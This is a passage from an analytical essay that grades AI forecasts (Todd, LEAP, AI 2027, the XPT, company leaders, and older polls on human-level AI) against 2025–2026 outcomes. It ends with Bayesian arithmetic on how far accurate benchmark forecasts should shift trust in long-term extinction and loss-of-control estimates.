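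Todd (2026) covers more forecasters and is much harsher. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
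| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most of LEAP: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

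These figures mostly agree with other sources. However, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected a time horizon slightly above 3 hours, so Mythos Preview fell just short of their forecasts. The forecasts were still badly off, because they were for December and the model nearly matched them before the survey closed.

The 5.7% share of working hours comes from the St. Louis Fed's August 2025 survey, not from the end of the year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 18% of hours as roughly four times the level at the time, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 amounted to expecting no growth. Some panellists may not have known how much people were already using AI.

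Todd's title is also an overstatement. Epoch AI's respondents forecast the FrontierMath result almost exactly. Months after they answered, Todd joined LEAP and gave a lower figure for a date one year later than theirs.

He has a stake in the result. He has been a LEAP panellist since August 2025, and earlier that year he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Evidence that AI is moving faster than expected makes that article look better. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he is open about his mistakes. Three of his forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the two that missed were much too slow. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly $120 billion a year by late November, on the most recent figures for each.

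Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a later step of the same size may take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to reach only 12%.

### How *AI 2027* graded itself

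The AI Futures Project put dates on many of the predictions in *AI 2027* so that people could check them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Each prediction in *AI 2027* was given a speed, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. The company was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted valuations would reach $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so the change took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted speed.

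Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

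The overall grade depends on how the scores are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged five categories of predictions and got 58–66%, depending on the details. Scoring the fifteen predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that the individual scores are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule.

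The grade rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. Some of the increase came from new data, but Lifland and colleagues had also removed the oldest predictions from the August grading, including the failed one about SWE-bench Verified, so the February and August figures are not strictly comparable. Both figures include a guess at how much AI speeds up research, which was the furthest behind the predictions. One of the group wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and that its score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how useful AI had been at the start.

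Several of the scenario's political predictions for 2026 were wrong. As far as the group knows, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, and American companies' security is worse than the scenario predicted. The group says its biggest error was overestimating public concern about AI, as Epoch AI's respondents also did.

By November, AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one important measure, how much it speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

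The group's forecasts have been less steady than this record suggests. Its dates moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder then moved earlier in the first quarter of 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August it had moved to November 2027.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts again surveyed AI researchers, and more than 1,000 took part. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, roughly thirty years after the survey. AI agents from OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in less than two years, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

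Other forecasts were closer but still too late. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, though with about a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 2030. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

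LEAP and Metaculus worded their questions differently. The Riemann proof fits LEAP's wording because Claude at least substantially helped with it. Metaculus requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. A mathematician guided Claude's approach, so the proof may never meet the Metaculus rules. Even so, 2054 was not a good forecast under any reading of the questions.

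In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called the solution of major conjectures "a distant prospect", even though AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. This caution had seemed sensible, because Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Todd had also expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

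*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved 94% of FrontierMath's ordinary questions but only 10 of the 49 open problems that accompany the benchmark. AI solved five of the ten by itself and the other five with human help. One of the ten was among the three problems classed as breakthroughs.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a larger count with more favorable results, found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Only 103 of them remained open, and 93 were partly solved. Mathematicians rarely write papers about problems they made no progress on, so these figures are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds.

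Solving problems is only part of a mathematician's work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) acknowledges a rush of AI results on famous problems but argues that mathematicians mainly want to discover significant truths and understand how they connect. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate how soon AI will prove theorems without also underestimating how soon it will take mathematicians' jobs.

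### Plateaus and crashes

People who thought AI was about to stall have a poor record. Funk (2024), who had written a book about bubbles, argued in April 2024 that rapid progress in automation was "an illusion". Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) said the industry kept promising breakthroughs around a corner "it never seems to turn". In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that hopes of AGI by 2027 were fading and that companies were less eager to give every employee an AI agent. Over the following year, Anthropic's quarterly sales grew about twelvefold.

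Some mathematicians judged the trend better. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) includes a bet, made in May, that AI's progress in mathematics was not about to plateau and that AI would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. Both predictions came true within six months.

Other sceptical claims remain open or have held up. The AI researcher Kersting told Fortune (2025) that computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever". It is too early to judge that forecast. In an article quoted by Understanding AI, Marcus argued that AI's errors may be one reason it had not brought the soaring productivity many in the industry predicted. More than a year later, productivity growth is still ordinary.

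Early warnings of a crash are harder to score, because most came without a date. Prices always fall eventually, so these warnings cannot be wrong, but they can be useless to an investor. Someone who sold a Nasdaq-100 fund at $100 in October 2024 would have seen the price reach about $152 by October 2026. A fall of 18%, roughly the size of the autumn sell-off, would only have brought it down to about $125.

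Bernstein and Cummings did better with their first warning, in October 2025. A rise of roughly 25% followed, which a 20% fall would have cancelled. Nvidia fell much more than 20%, but the Nasdaq fell slightly less.

The sell-off also had several causes. In early November, for example, the Nasdaq-100 lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). People who predicted a crash because AI would not make enough money were partly right about prices, but it is too early to say whether they were right about profits. Metaculus forecasters who gave only a 1% chance of a crash in the last five weeks of 2025 were right, though the question was easy.

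### Missed dates and lost jobs

Company leaders have often been wrong about dates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions, of which five had come due by August 2026. Four had failed:

- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025;
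- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly because he measures how late their predictions were. He thinks anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. His verdict is compatible with the Ledger's, since something promised for 2025 that arrived in 2026 would count as a failure in the Ledger, but the leader who promised it would still have been closer than a researcher who expected it in 2040. The Ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and bold claims fail more often than careful ones. One of Amodei's predictions is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting AI "broadly better than almost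 all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

The Ledger's one success is the Olympiad gold medal, on which Yudkowsky had bet against Christiano. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast, though both thought the medal was unlikely.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the clearest failed forecast of lost jobs. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals are still short of them. He was less wrong about the technology, which now helps to find breast cancers, than about its effect on employment. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (June 2026), Hamel and Zanini concluded that the data did not support forecasts of mass job losses. Call centres and young office workers may be early exceptions, but the declines in employment there are modest.

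Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. The economy has also behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would so far. Such forecasts are easy to get right, however. Assuming no change also did well in the XPT, and it will keep doing well until something changes. These results also don't show whose long-range view is correct, because someone who expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth and someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s could both have predicted the ordinary growth of 2025.

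### Older predictions of human-level AI

Failed predictions go back much further. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 17% chose twenty years, which would have been the early 1990s, 19% chose fifty, and a more cautious 25% chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

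Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 asking when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. No such AI existed by 2022, which was the likely outcome under a 10% forecast.

Müller and Bostrom observe that predictions tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. This is a good reason to distrust a date based only on a feeling that the technology is a generation away, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast that extends measured trends, which earlier forecasters mostly could not do.

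Trends can also mislead a forecaster who measures the wrong one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when there would be enough computing power for human-level AI. A retrospective by Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

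### How much a good record proves

The resolved questions about AI are few, and they overlap. Take a reader of the XPT results who starts out thinking that the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right about the speed of AI progress. By Bayes' rule, each result should shift the odds in proportion to the probabilities the two groups gave it. For the MATH result this is 21.4 / 9.3, or 2.3 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives

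2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1,

which would make the reader more than 98% sure of the experts.

That calculation treats the four results as independent, but the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If they count as only one piece of evidence, it is more appropriate to use the ratio of the averages, 24.6 / 9.7, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or about 72%. The correct figure is probably between the two estimates.

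The same evidence should hardly change either group's estimate of extinction. Suppose that behind their medians of 0.38% and 3%, the superforecasters gave very capable AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and the AI experts gave it 90%. Their estimates of the danger if it does arrive would then be 0.38 / 0.8 ≈ 0.48% and 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3%. Now suppose that a run of fast progress raises the chance of arrival to 95% and 98%:

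| | Chance that very capable AI arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80% → 95% | 0.48% | 0.38% | 0.45% |
| AI experts | 90% → 98% | 3.3% | 3% | 3.3% |

The experts' estimate is still about seven times the superforecasters', because the groups mainly disagree about the third column, which no benchmark score measures. A reader who trusts the two groups equally about the danger would raise their average estimate from 1.7% to 1.9%. It would be a mistake to give the experts 98% of the weight on extinction as well because they were right about MATH. Doing so would raise the reader's estimate to 3.2%.

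The XPT results don't support trusting forecasters' estimates of long-term risk more because their shorter-term forecasts were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

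Fast progress would matter more to someone who thinks the danger depends on how long researchers have to prepare, and that person should raise the third column as well. This is much of the reason Christiano's estimates went up in 2026. But how far to raise the column depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and forecasting test scores well doesn't show that a forecaster knows how hard that is.

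Accuracy about benchmarks is somewhat more relevant to forecasts of economic growth, since AI cannot transform work it cannot do. But Epoch AI's respondents were nearly right about FrontierMath and wrong by a factor of two about revenue. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean. This is largely why Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

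Before the XPT began, Karger, one of its organisers, warned with Atanasov and Tetlock in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk. Feedback comes slowly, they wrote, and it is hard to find short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones.

Humanity's survival so far is also very weak evidence against forecasts of extinction. If the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance of extinction by the end of 2026 would be only about 0.15%. Suppose a reader thought the experts and someone who saw no risk were equally likely to be right. Survival through 2026 would lower the reader's trust in the experts from 50% to 49.96%. Most people who worry about extinction expect the risk to come later, once AI is more capable, so survival until then is even weaker evidence against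 their view.

Christiano's forecasts are easier to test because they cover the next few years. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to his September 2026 figure, 15% for losing control within three years, and to a sceptic's 1%. If September 2029 arrives with people still in control, the reader should lower the weight on Christiano's view from 50% to

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) ≈ 46%.
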